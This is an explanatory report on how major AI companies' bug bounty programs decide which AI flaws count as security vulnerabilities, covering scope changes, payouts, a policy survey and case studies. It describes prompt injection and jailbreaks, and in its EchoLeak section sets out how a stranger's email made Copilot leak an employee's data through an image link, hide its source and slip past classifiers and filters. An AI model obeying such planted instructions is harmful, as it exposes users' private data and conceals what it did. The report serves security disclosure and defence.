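# What counts as a security vulnerability in AI bug bounties, and what is treated as model behavior

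## What a bug bounty pays for, and what is different about AI products

In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers for reports of flaws in its products that meet its published rules. Google has run one continuously since November 2010, and its programs paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI) and Anthropic (Claude) now accept reports on their AI products through bounties too. Each has had to decide which flaws in a chatbot count as security vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker can use to reach data or systems, and which are only something the model said. A vulnerability report can earn thousands of dollars, but researchers who report model behavior are usually just referred to a feedback form, even if they did as much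 work.

### From report to payment

Every bug bounty has a scope, which is the set of products and kinds of flaw for which the program accepts or rewards reports. The general rules of Google's Vulnerability Reward Program cover any design or implementation issue that "substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data", such as authorization flaws and server-side code execution. The rules also list many exclusions. Google will probably not pay for a flaw that works only if the victim types the attacker's code into Google Maps by hand and then double-clicks an error message, and it typically does not pay for one that affects only people with outdated browsers. Conventional programs were rejecting accurate reports of real defects long before they received reports about chatbots.

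The researcher then has to show the flaw working by sending the steps to reproduce it, usually with a proof of concept (a small demonstration of the attack). Under Anthropic's bounty rules, a report without enough detail to reproduce the issue earns nothing. Microsoft research manager Andrew Paverd described the next stage, which security teams call triage, in *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Timing starts when the report arrives. Staff at the Microsoft Security Response Center reproduce the problem, asking the researcher about any unclear steps. They then assess its severity with the engineers who own the product, while those engineers start on a fix. If the report qualifies, the payment process follows.

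Rewards depend largely on severity. Microsoft uses a table, called a "bug bar", that assigns a severity to each type of flaw according to its effect. OpenAI's security bounty starts from a taxonomy by Bugcrowd, which hosts the program, but OpenAI can adjust the result. Google's reviewers consider only the impact that a report demonstrates. As of early 2025, the examples in Google's rules list rewards of $13,337 for a flaw that exposes a user's saved address and $7,500 for one that reveals only how many messages a user sent in a day, although the second flaw was in a product in a more sensitive tier. Google also raises the reward by 50% for an exceptional report, which includes a root-cause analysis and a proposed patch or other mitigation, and halves it for a poor one.

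Two people often find the same flaw. Under Google's rules, only the first person to alert the company to a "previously unknown" flaw qualifies. That wording also implies a known-issue exclusion, the security term for a rule that a flaw the vendor already knows of or is working on earns nothing. OpenAI promises credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. For ordinary software, it is safe to assume that staff can tell one flaw from another, as both rules require, and that a repair will follow, as OpenAI's rule also requires.

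Finally, programs ask researchers, who generally want to publish, to delay disclosure so that the company has time to fix the flaw first. OpenAI aims to authorize publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Google sets no such date in its rules and asks for reasonable notice. Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* states that "we buy bugs, not silence", meaning that the company does not demand secrecy in return for the money.

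### Unpaid channels and safe harbor

A vulnerability disclosure program accepts security reports but does not pay for them. HackerOne, which hosts both disclosure and bounty programs for other companies, lists five parts of a disclosure program in its guide *VDP vs BBP*: a statement of purpose, a scope, a safe harbor, instructions for reporting, and an explanation of how the company will evaluate reports. A bounty program adds a reward structure. According to HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, people who report to unpaid programs typically get thanks and public recognition, and some get a T-shirt. A company can also switch from one model to the other, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it closed its unpaid program to new reports and sent researchers to its bounty program (Anthropic, 2026).

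Safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over research that follows the program's rules. It exists because many countries define illegal hacking so broadly that a person who accidentally finds a flaw and reports it may be at legal risk. GitHub, the code-hosting service, states in its bounty terms that research within its policy is "authorized" conduct under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Liability under that law depends on whether access was authorized, so the statement removes the company's main ground for complaint.

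Much research on AI models involves no break-in. A researcher may only type prompts until the model misbehaves, which breaches the terms of service even if it bypasses no security control. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, objected that leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research and exposed researchers to account bans or lawsuits. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. HackerOne (2026) introduced one for AI research in January 2026, which companies on its platform can adopt. It covers the probing of model behavior, unintended outputs and safety bypasses. HackerOne tells its customers that adopting it does not change a program's scope, so a company may promise not to sue over a safety bypass and still decline to pay for it. OpenAI's security bounty rules, for example, extend safe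 harbor to research on the model issues that they exclude from reward.

### Why language models fit the process badly

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Comparison with an older attack makes the security consequences easier to see. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can type something that the database will execute, and perhaps steal every record in it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterized query, which sends the input separately from the command so that the database never treats the input as an instruction.

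David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. The operator's instructions, the user's question and the email the user wants summarized all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Security engineers normally place checks at a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parties with different permissions. The model enforces no such boundary inside a prompt. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to prioritize its operator or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection.

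He advises limiting the damage instead, with conventional controls on what the system can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to privileged tools while it does so. This matters for bounties because a company that cannot fix the model's confusion can still make an ordinary repair, such as removing a tool or adding a confirmation step.

Several terms recur in the programs' rules.

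| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Instructions that the user types to make a model depart from its operator's instructions | A customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and offer a discount |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions that a third party plants in material the model reads for a user | A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it |
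| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model produce content its safeguards should refuse | A user obtains instructions for a weapon by presenting the request as a scene in a play |
| Hallucination | False or invented output that the model presents as fact | A chatbot makes up a password and offers it as a company secret |
| Agent | An AI system that uses tools to act, for example by sending email, running code or browsing | An assistant reads a user's inbox and sends the replies |
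| Content issue | A report about what a model says (harmful, false, biased or infringing), not about access to data or systems | A user complains that a chatbot gave a biased answer |

A user's prompt is a jailbreak if it defeats the model's safeguards and a direct prompt injection if it defeats the operator's instructions, so one prompt can be both. Anthropic also distinguishes a universal jailbreak, a single technique that consistently defeats the safeguards across a wide range of topics.

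Hallucination complicates triage because it can corrupt a researcher's evidence. If someone asks a chatbot to run a system command and gets back a convincing list of files, the model may have run the command, or it may have written what such a list usually looks like. OpenAI's security rules exclude cases where the model simulates a computer, as well as code that runs inside the sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI provides for running code. Anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the machine, and the rules include a sample of that output from inside the sandbox.

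Problems in AI products can also be hard to reproduce. Google reported in its 2024 post that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough for its staff to reproduce the behavior. Closely related models answer the same prompt differently, and an issue can disappear and return as the company adjusts the model. Even the same model with the same settings may respond differently to the same input. When an attempt fails, Google's reviewers cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior occurs only about once in a hundred tries. A bounty program can address this by setting a minimum success rate. When OpenAI (2026) announced a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems, it required that an attack in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent work at least 50% of the time. This gives reviewers a standard to test against, but an attacker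 who can send the same email to thousands of people could succeed with a much lower rate.

Duplicate reports are also harder to recognize. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and Google said it struggled to write a rule for jailbreaks that respected its "first reporter wins" principle.

An engineer can close a hole in a website by changing a few lines of code, but a model's tendency to give harmful answers comes from its training, so the repair may be of a different kind. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, gave this as a reason for keeping content issues out of Google's new AI bounty. They wrote that the remedy is "long-term, model-wide safety training", and that the product's feedback button collects the details safety teams need for it, such as the model version and the user's context. Google had drawn a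 related distinction for its conventional products in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which separate a security vulnerability, where a loophole needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and needs protections around it. Yet Google rewards reports of abuse risks, so the lack of a clean patch has not always ruled out payment.

The practical effect of these difficulties is less clear than the companies' explanations suggest. In the first year, Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products, and about one in six led the product team to make a change, a similar rate to its wider program. But Google had already excluded jailbreaks, so this rate cannot show how often the hardest reports would have led to changes.

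### Three reports about a chatbot

Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, lets users generate images and then edit them. *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) describes a flaw in this feature. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, intercepted the request his browser sent after he clicked the Edit button. The request contained the image's identification number. When he replaced it with the number of another user's image, Meta's server returned that user's prompt and what the model had generated. The server accepted the request from any logged-in user without checking who owned the image. An attacker could take these numbers from shared links or guess them, since they followed a predictable format.

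Sandeep reported the flaw on December 26, 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix on January 24, 2025 and a full one by April 24. It paid him $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. A press release from AppSecure reports a further $4,550 for related issues. When the story came out in July 2025, the security company Malwarebytes covered it under the title *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). That title is a little broader than the published demonstration, in which the attacker needed an account and the steps recovered image prompts and their results.

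This is plainly a vulnerability, and it has almost nothing to do with the language model, since the same mistake on a photo-sharing site would have had the same effect. The altered request did not depend on the model's wording, the victim was another user, and an ownership check fixed the problem. Harm alone does not explain the ruling, though. A month earlier, Malwarebytes had reported that strangers could read Meta AI conversations in the app's public Discover feed, where many users had shared them without realizing it. Meta insisted that this was not a bug. Users had shared the conversations in the feed, but not the ones that the editing request opened.

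If a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing and reports it, bug bounty programs usually reject the report. OpenAI's safety bounty gives rude language as an example of an out-of-scope jailbreak, and its security rules exclude "getting the model to say bad things to you". The user who receives the abuse requested it, and no single patch would stop the next attempt.

The remaining report concerns an assistant with access to a user's email. A stranger sends the user a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to summarize the inbox and forward the summary to the stranger. When the user asks what has come in that morning, the assistant reads the message and sends the stranger the summary. Security researchers call this data exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* noted that Google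 lists an almost identical attack among the bugs that qualify for its AI bounty. Paverd singled out private data leaks through prompt injection as one of the more interesting things that Microsoft's researchers had sent in.

Like the Meta AI flaw, the email attack has an innocent victim. But it happens because a model follows instructions in text it reads, which it may do on one run and not on the next, and no developer knows how to rule this out. A severity table written for missing ownership checks has no obvious row for such an attack, so the programs had to write new rules. Paverd said Microsoft first extended its bug bar to AI systems and then built its AI bounty on that.

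## The five programs and how their scope has changed since 2023

Four of the five companies wrote their first rules for AI flaws in 2023. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April. Microsoft published severity ratings for AI systems in August and opened a bounty for Bing's chatbot in October. Google published its criteria for AI reports that same month. Meta added generative AI features to its existing bounty. Anthropic's earliest policy on HackerOne dates from August 2024.

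All five programs have revised their rules since 2023. Most revisions changed where reports go and how staff rate them, and fewer changed what the companies will pay for. Every public program that mentions jailbreaks still excludes them.

### OpenAI adds a safety bounty

OpenAI left model safety out of its bounty from the start. The program rewards conventional security flaws, such as one that lets users access data or features they don't have permission to use. For almost three years, OpenAI had no standing public bounty for anything else.

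On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of risks that do not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability. The largest category concerns agents. It covers cases where an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent or an agent performs a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website, as well as other harmful actions if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". It also covers agents that connect to outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections), as long as the researcher follows the tool operator's terms. Another category is proprietary information, including model output that reveals information about the model's reasoning.

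The remaining category, account and platform integrity, covers problems that any online service with free accounts has, such as getting past controls on automated use, manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evading a ban. OpenAI put these in the safety program because the person evading a ban may not have broken into anything. If that person gains access to a feature the account has no permission to use, the report belongs in the security program.

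OpenAI staff from both programs triage the safety submissions and can move a report from one program to the other, depending on its scope and on which team owns the problem. OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its list case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in private campaigns that OpenAI occasionally runs on particular harms.

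If an email hijacks an assistant and steals the user's data, Microsoft classifies the attack as a security vulnerability, while OpenAI lists the same kind of attack in its safety program. Both companies pay for reports of such attacks. A researcher therefore can't determine whether OpenAI rewards a flaw just from whether OpenAI calls it a vulnerability.

### Google moves from techniques to effects

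Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports on October 26, 2023, three months after it and other companies had made voluntary AI commitments at the White House. It drew the criteria from the work of its AI Red Team, the employees who attack Google's own AI systems to find weaknesses. They sorted reports mainly by the attacker's technique:

| Category in 2023 | What the attacker does |
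|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Writes prompts that influence the model in ways the application did not intend |
| Training-data extraction | Recovers text that the model memorized in training |
| Manipulating models | Covertly changes the model, for example by tampering with its training data, so that it misbehaves on cue |
| Adversarial perturbation | Alters an input so that the model gives a consistent but highly unexpected output |
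| Model theft | Extracts the architecture or weights of a confidential model |

Google then listed scenarios within each category as in or out of scope, usually based on their effect. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a Google model was in scope only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. For everything else, Google would accept any flaw that clearly met its existing standards for a security or abuse issue. It would not pay for reports of using an AI product to do harm that other tools already made possible, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source software that public scanners could also find.

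These criteria were part of Google's Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which usually covers the misuse of legitimate features. After a year, Google had paid a little over $50,000 for reports on generative AI. Researchers had consistently told the company to "do more", particularly on jailbreaks. The team replied that it was reassessing the scope but could make no promises. In the meantime, it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

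Google made a larger change on October 6, 2025, when Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google moved AI issues out of the abuse program and put abuse and security rewards under a single set of rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, one panel now reviews every report and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table. Researchers therefore no longer lose money when a reviewer classifies their finding as abuse rather than a vulnerability.

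The new program lists its qualifying flaws mostly by their effect on the victim or Google. SecurityWeek reported that they include attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, or copy a model's parameters. "Prompt attack" is no longer a heading, and SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But Google pays for several effects that a prompt injection can cause. These rules are consistent if Google means that an injection earns nothing when it changes only the model's answer.

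Google also sorts its AI products into tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, and the standard tier includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. The top base reward for flagship products is $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. The difference suggests that Google considers the first kind of attack somewhat more serious.

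A flaw in an AI product qualifies for this program only if interaction with a generative model is "an integral part" of it, according to Google's definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The Meta AI flaw that Sandeep found would not qualify, because he got other users' prompts by changing a number in a web request. The same mistake in Gemini would presumably go to Google's general program. Google's Chrome program also has its own categories for AI features, added in 2025.

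The payment totals suggest that much of the useful work happened outside the open programs. When Google launched its AI program, it had paid over $430,000 for AI issues since 2023. An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 had produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, most of the money came from that event. Google paid roughly $5,700 per report filed at the event, compared with about $360 in the open program's first year. The invited researchers were presumably better than average, and Google may also have directed them to more valuable targets, so the gap doesn't reflect the rules alone.

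### Microsoft starts with severity

Microsoft based its AI bounty on severity ratings that it published on August 8, 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The ratings added three categories to the company's existing bug bar. *Inference manipulation* means changing the model's response to a particular request without changing the model, for example by injecting a command. *Model manipulation* means tampering with the model during training. *Inferential information disclosure* means working out something confidential from the model's behavior, such as the contents of its training data or another user's input.

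The new categories supplemented Microsoft's ordinary ones. Microsoft rates downloading a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as information disclosure, and an attack that makes the model respond slowly as denial of service. For both kinds of manipulation, Microsoft put flaws that affected only the attacker out of scope and asked researchers to report them through the product's feedback channel.

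Microsoft announced the bounty in October at BlueHat, its security conference, after a trial in which invited researchers tested its AI products. It covered Bing Chat and Bing Image Creator in web browsers, and Bing's AI features in Edge, Skype and the Microsoft Start app. Microsoft extended it to Copilot in April 2024, according to eWeek.

Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced three changes in February 2025. Microsoft added more consumer Copilot products to the program. It began to rate Copilot reports under its classification for online services as well as the one for AI, so that conventional web flaws in Copilot also had a rating. It also offered up to $5,000 for flaws of moderate severity, which had previously earned nothing. This last change matters particularly for attacks on training data, because finding out whether a confidential record was in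 the training set is a moderate flaw in the 2026 version of the AI classification.

By June 2026, Microsoft had also rewritten parts of the AI classification. It had renamed "command injection" to "prompt injection" and removed the category for tampering during training. In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, as a type of vulnerability, but the 2026 version explicitly excludes it.

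The most visible addition since the 2023 announcement is a table of eleven categories of content issues, including weapons information that is not readily available to the public, election misinformation, unfair treatment of demographic groups, and offensive language. Microsoft doesn't assign these issues a severity. It decides only whether an issue is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the model's response was and whether the information was available elsewhere. Microsoft describes this as an emerging area and welcomes submissions. But its bounties set payments by severity, so a content report can be investigated without earning a payment.

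Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, has had a separate program. From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft offered rewards for flaws of critical or important severity in the product, but only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. The rewards suggest how Microsoft ranked AI attacks. For a high-quality report of a critical flaw, it offered $30,000 for code injection and $8,000 for inference manipulation. It also offered $8,000 for cross-site scripting, a common web flaw that lets an attacker's script run in someone else's browser. Microsoft revised the program's exclusions on March 4, halfway through the event.

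Copilot uses models from OpenAI, and by May 2026 Microsoft was telling researchers to report vulnerabilities in those models directly to OpenAI. A researcher who finds that Copilot misbehaves may not be able to tell whether the model or Microsoft's software around it is responsible, and therefore which company's rules apply.

The other change is a wider scope at Microsoft, under a policy it calls "In Scope By Default". ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reported that the company was extending its bounties to all its products, including those that had never had a program and even some that contain third-party code. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* partly credits the policy for a record year, in which 562 researchers shared more than $20 million, up from 344 researchers and $17 million the year before. The policy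 helps researchers who find flaws in unlisted products, but it does much less for those who report offensive output, because the usual objection to their reports is not about which product is affected.

### Meta and Anthropic keep a single set of rules

Meta added generative AI features to its general bounty in 2023 and never created a separate AI program. In 2024, it described what it wanted from language-model research. As of April 2026, Meta's scope page lists the meta.ai website among the eligible targets, along with Facebook, WhatsApp and the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. In the page's one sentence on language models, Meta expresses interest in reports that show "integral privacy or security issues" with them, including ways to leak or extract training data.

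The page does not mention prompt injection, jailbreaks or hallucinations. It excludes "content injection", but that is an older term for making a site display text or HTML of the attacker's choosing. A researcher who hijacks Meta AI with a planted instruction therefore has to rely on the general rule that a report must identify a security or privacy risk in a Meta service. Meta reserves the right to decide how serious the risk is. It would seem that stealing private messages qualifies and getting a rude answer does not, but the researcher has to judge this without the examples that Google and Microsoft provide.

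Anthropic's rules have changed more. HackerOne's version history lists ten versions of Anthropic's unpaid disclosure policy, dated from August 6, 2024 to May 7, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The first was a HackerOne-style template with the program's label, "Anthropic (VDP)", wherever the company's name belonged. It covered any digital asset that Anthropic owned and did not mention AI models.

That template excluded attacks that researchers could carry out only on themselves, "unless a method to attack a different user can be demonstrated". This rule would have excluded most jailbreaks, but not an email that hijacked another person's assistant.

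Anthropic replaced the entire text of its policy on September 3, 2024. The new version covered technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations and SQL injection. It dropped the rule about attacking oneself and added two exclusions for AI, one for "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and one for content issues with prompts and responses. It invited researchers to email jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a separate address instead.

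The next five versions left those exclusions unchanged. Most edits dealt with how researchers should behave and what they could publish. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic asked anyone whose finding affected several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promised never to restrict such reports. In February 2026 it began to require a working proof of concept and warned that it might close false or theoretical reports written by an automated scanner or an AI system.

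The public paid program took over on May 7, 2026. Anthropic's published policy limits it to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". The policy excludes issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic runs a separate model-safety bounty for some of these issues, which researchers have to apply to join.

Anthropic's 2026 exclusion is narrower than its 2024 one. The 2024 policy excluded adversarial testing of models, while the 2026 policy excludes issues with what the model says. Suppose a researcher plants an instruction on a web page and gets Claude to send a private file to a stranger. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could have rejected the report as adversarial testing, even though a file was stolen. Under the 2026 policy, the researcher can argue that the product's code is flawed because it should have stopped the file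 from leaving.

Neither policy text names prompt injection, though, so this is an inference from the wording. Anthropic also keeps discretion over its exclusions. The policy refers to "core" and "non-core" vulnerabilities, and Anthropic counts new features as non-core for a month if it releases them as betas or research previews. HackerOne lists the covered assets in a table separate from the policy.

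Anthropic and Microsoft both treat warning users about a flaw as a lesser outcome than fixing it. Anthropic may pay $100, at the company's discretion, for a borderline report that leads it only to describe a security risk in its documentation. Microsoft's rules for the 365 Copilot event listed flaws that a documentation update could address among those that typically earn nothing.

### Which document applies to a report

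A researcher with a flaw in an AI product may have to consult more than one document, particularly at Google and Microsoft.

| Company | Document | What it governs | Start date | Text described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | Conventional flaws, including access beyond a user's permissions | April 2023 | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | March 25, 2026 | March 2026 |
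| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program rules | Security and abuse issues in which a generative model plays an integral part | October 6, 2025 | October 2025 |
| Google | General and Chrome program rules | Ordinary flaws in AI products; AI features in Chrome | General program 2010; Chrome AI categories 2025 | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty rules | Which consumer Copilot products and reports can earn money | October 2023, for Bing | May 2026 |
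| Microsoft | AI severity classification | Severity of AI-specific flaws; which content issues Microsoft investigates | August 8, 2023 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Online services classification | Severity of conventional flaws in Copilot | Applied to Copilot since February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Meta | Meta Bug Bounty scope and terms | All of Meta's products, with one sentence on language models | AI features since 2023 | April 2026 |
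| Anthropic | Anthropic Bug Bounty policy | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including the coding agent Claude Code | May 7, 2026 | May 2026 |

Microsoft rates a flaw's severity separately from deciding whether it earns a bounty. A flaw can have a severity rating and still earn nothing, because the bounty rules exclude that type of report or do not cover the product. At OpenAI, a report falls under one of two documents, and staff will move it if it arrives under the wrong one.

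### How typical the five programs are

Most AI companies publish less guidance for researchers than these five do. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from nine categories of AI product tracked by the market-research firm Gartner, and looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in the standard file that websites use to publish a security contact.

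The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). The other 168 had some kind of document, though some of these documents contained only a contact address and a few lines of text. AI vulnerabilities were mentioned by 48 companies (18% of the 264). The researchers split the relevant passages from those 48 into 422 units and coded each by topic. Two of them independently coded the same 100 units, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

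Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies, most of which develop models, clarify which AI reports they accept. The 115 "silent" companies, which typically sell applications that use generative AI, have a policy that does not address AI reports. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", meaning that they reject AI reports or have no channel for reports. Most of this last group appear to lack a channel rather than refuse AI reports, so the label makes the industry sound more hostile than it is. If all 96 companies without a channel are in the group, as the definition implies, only seven have a channel and reject AI reports.

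Where companies do take a position, they agree about some kinds of report much more than others.

| Kind of report | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Violations of traditional security goals, such as unauthorized access to data | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
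| Hallucination | 17% |

These percentages cannot be shares of all 264 companies, because 71% of 264 is 187 and only 48 companies mention AI vulnerabilities. The prompt-injection figure must describe a much smaller group, presumably the companies among the 48 whose policies take a position on prompt injection. If so, some of the percentages may be based on a couple of dozen policies or fewer, and a difference such as 80% versus 71% could be due to a few companies. The gap between 90% for model extraction and 17% for hallucination is too large to explain that way.

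The sample also includes unpaid disclosure programs, so a company counted among the 27% with jailbreaks in scope may not pay for them. The order of the table still matches the rules of the five large programs fairly well. They pay for reports of stolen data and stolen models, decide on prompt injection according to the circumstances, and exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations from their public bounties. The five are unusual mainly in how much detail they have published. Meta is the exception, since its one sentence on language models is closer to the 115 programs that have published nothing on the subject than to Google's table of scenarios.

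To see whether policies kept up with events, Piao and colleagues collected archived versions of the 48 policies and found 205 changes to the passages on AI. The earliest mention of AI dated from 2018. They compared the policies with 260 academic articles and 320 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Companies tended to clarify their rules after researchers had written about a problem and after incidents had occurred. Policies and academic papers mostly dealt with technical attacks, while most of the incidents concerned what a model said or showed.

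That mismatch could mean that bounties neglect the harms people suffer, or it could come from how the database works. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, and they can see a chatbot's offensive answer much more easily than a data leak that a company fixed quietly after a private report. The database also includes discrimination and misinformation, which security teams have never regarded as their job. So the comparison is weak evidence that the programs have their priorities wrong. The finding about delay is easier to accept, because a company can hardly write a rule for an attack that nobody has described. Companies then differ in how long they take. Microsoft had a severity rating for injected commands in August 2023, while Anthropic's policy text still did not mention them in May 2026.

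## Hidden instructions in someone else's email: asking who the victim is

None of the five companies pays for every prompt injection. Google and Microsoft have published the most detail on which ones they pay for, and both companies' rules depend mainly on whether the flaw lets an attacker harm someone else (the victim test). An email that makes an assistant steal an employee's files clearly passes. But reviewers and researchers have disagreed publicly over reports to Anthropic and Microsoft, and the test is unclear when the attacker gains only a misleading response.

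### An old rule about attacking yourself

Web security programs used a version of this test long before chatbots. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's script can usually do much of what the victim can do on the site. But sometimes the script runs only for the person who typed it in, which researchers call self-XSS. That person gains nothing because they already control the account. To harm anyone else, an attacker would have to persuade a victim to paste the code.

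Anthropic's August 2024 template had the usual rule about self-inflicted attacks, with an exception for attacks on a different user. The exception matters because researchers often find a way to attack another user. If a link can fill in the vulnerable field automatically, an attacker can exploit the same defect against someone else by getting them to click the link.

A user who types an injection into their own chat is much like someone who pastes a script into their own browser. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the rules for the consumer versions of Copilot, therefore excludes prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". Microsoft applies the same exclusion to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Paverd explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in 2024 that researchers must report an injection that can harm other users, but one that only makes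 the AI behave "slightly differently" may not meet the bar.

Google's 2023 criteria also focused on victims. Google accepted injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts or assets, as well as injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect "victim users". It rejected misleading or prohibited content that people generate in their own sessions. Neither accepted case covers an injection that only steals data, so a researcher who found one had to rely on the general provision for clear security or abuse issues. The 2025 program filled this gap with a category for leaks of sensitive information.

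Researchers may not attack strangers, which makes it slightly awkward to prove that a flaw has a victim. Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise any account the researcher does not own, and Microsoft asks people to set up a test account for Copilot research. So a careful researcher sends the malicious email from one of their own accounts to another. Because the researcher is then both attacker and victim, reviewers have to ask whether a stranger could have sent the email and whether an ordinary user could have received it.

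### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could steal this material by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June. Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. A year earlier, Paverd had said the industry was still discussing which AI flaws belonged in that catalog.

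*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack by someone who had no account at the victim's company and could not query its Copilot. The attacker wrote the email, and Copilot read it because its search retrieved it while answering an employee's question. The stolen data came from emails and files available to that employee, who had only asked Copilot about work.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker had to get the data out another way. The planted instructions made Copilot add an image to its answer, with the stolen data written into the image's web address. When the employee's app displayed the answer, it tried to load the image and so sent the data to the attacker's server. The instructions also told Copilot not to cite the email as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

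Microsoft already had defenses against this. A classifier scanned incoming text for planted instructions, but Aim's email read like a normal request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in another format. The app also blocked images from unapproved domains. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

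The attack crossed a trust boundary twice, once when a stranger's text entered the same prompt as the employee's files and again when data from those files left the company. Between these two points, Copilot opened only what the employee was allowed to open, so an ordinary permission check would have found nothing wrong. The problem was that a stranger had decided what Copilot did with the employee's access. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation".

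Microsoft could fix EchoLeak without first teaching the model to ignore every planted instruction, because the link filter and the list of approved domains are conventional software. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external messages. The work still took months. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems around the flaw in May. It finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against its customers.

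The flaw had no known victims, but Microsoft still rated it critical. Microsoft scored it 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale for vulnerabilities, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both entries, the attacker needs no privileges and no user interaction. The victim test is about what an attacker could do to someone, since waiting for real victims would defeat the purpose of a bounty.

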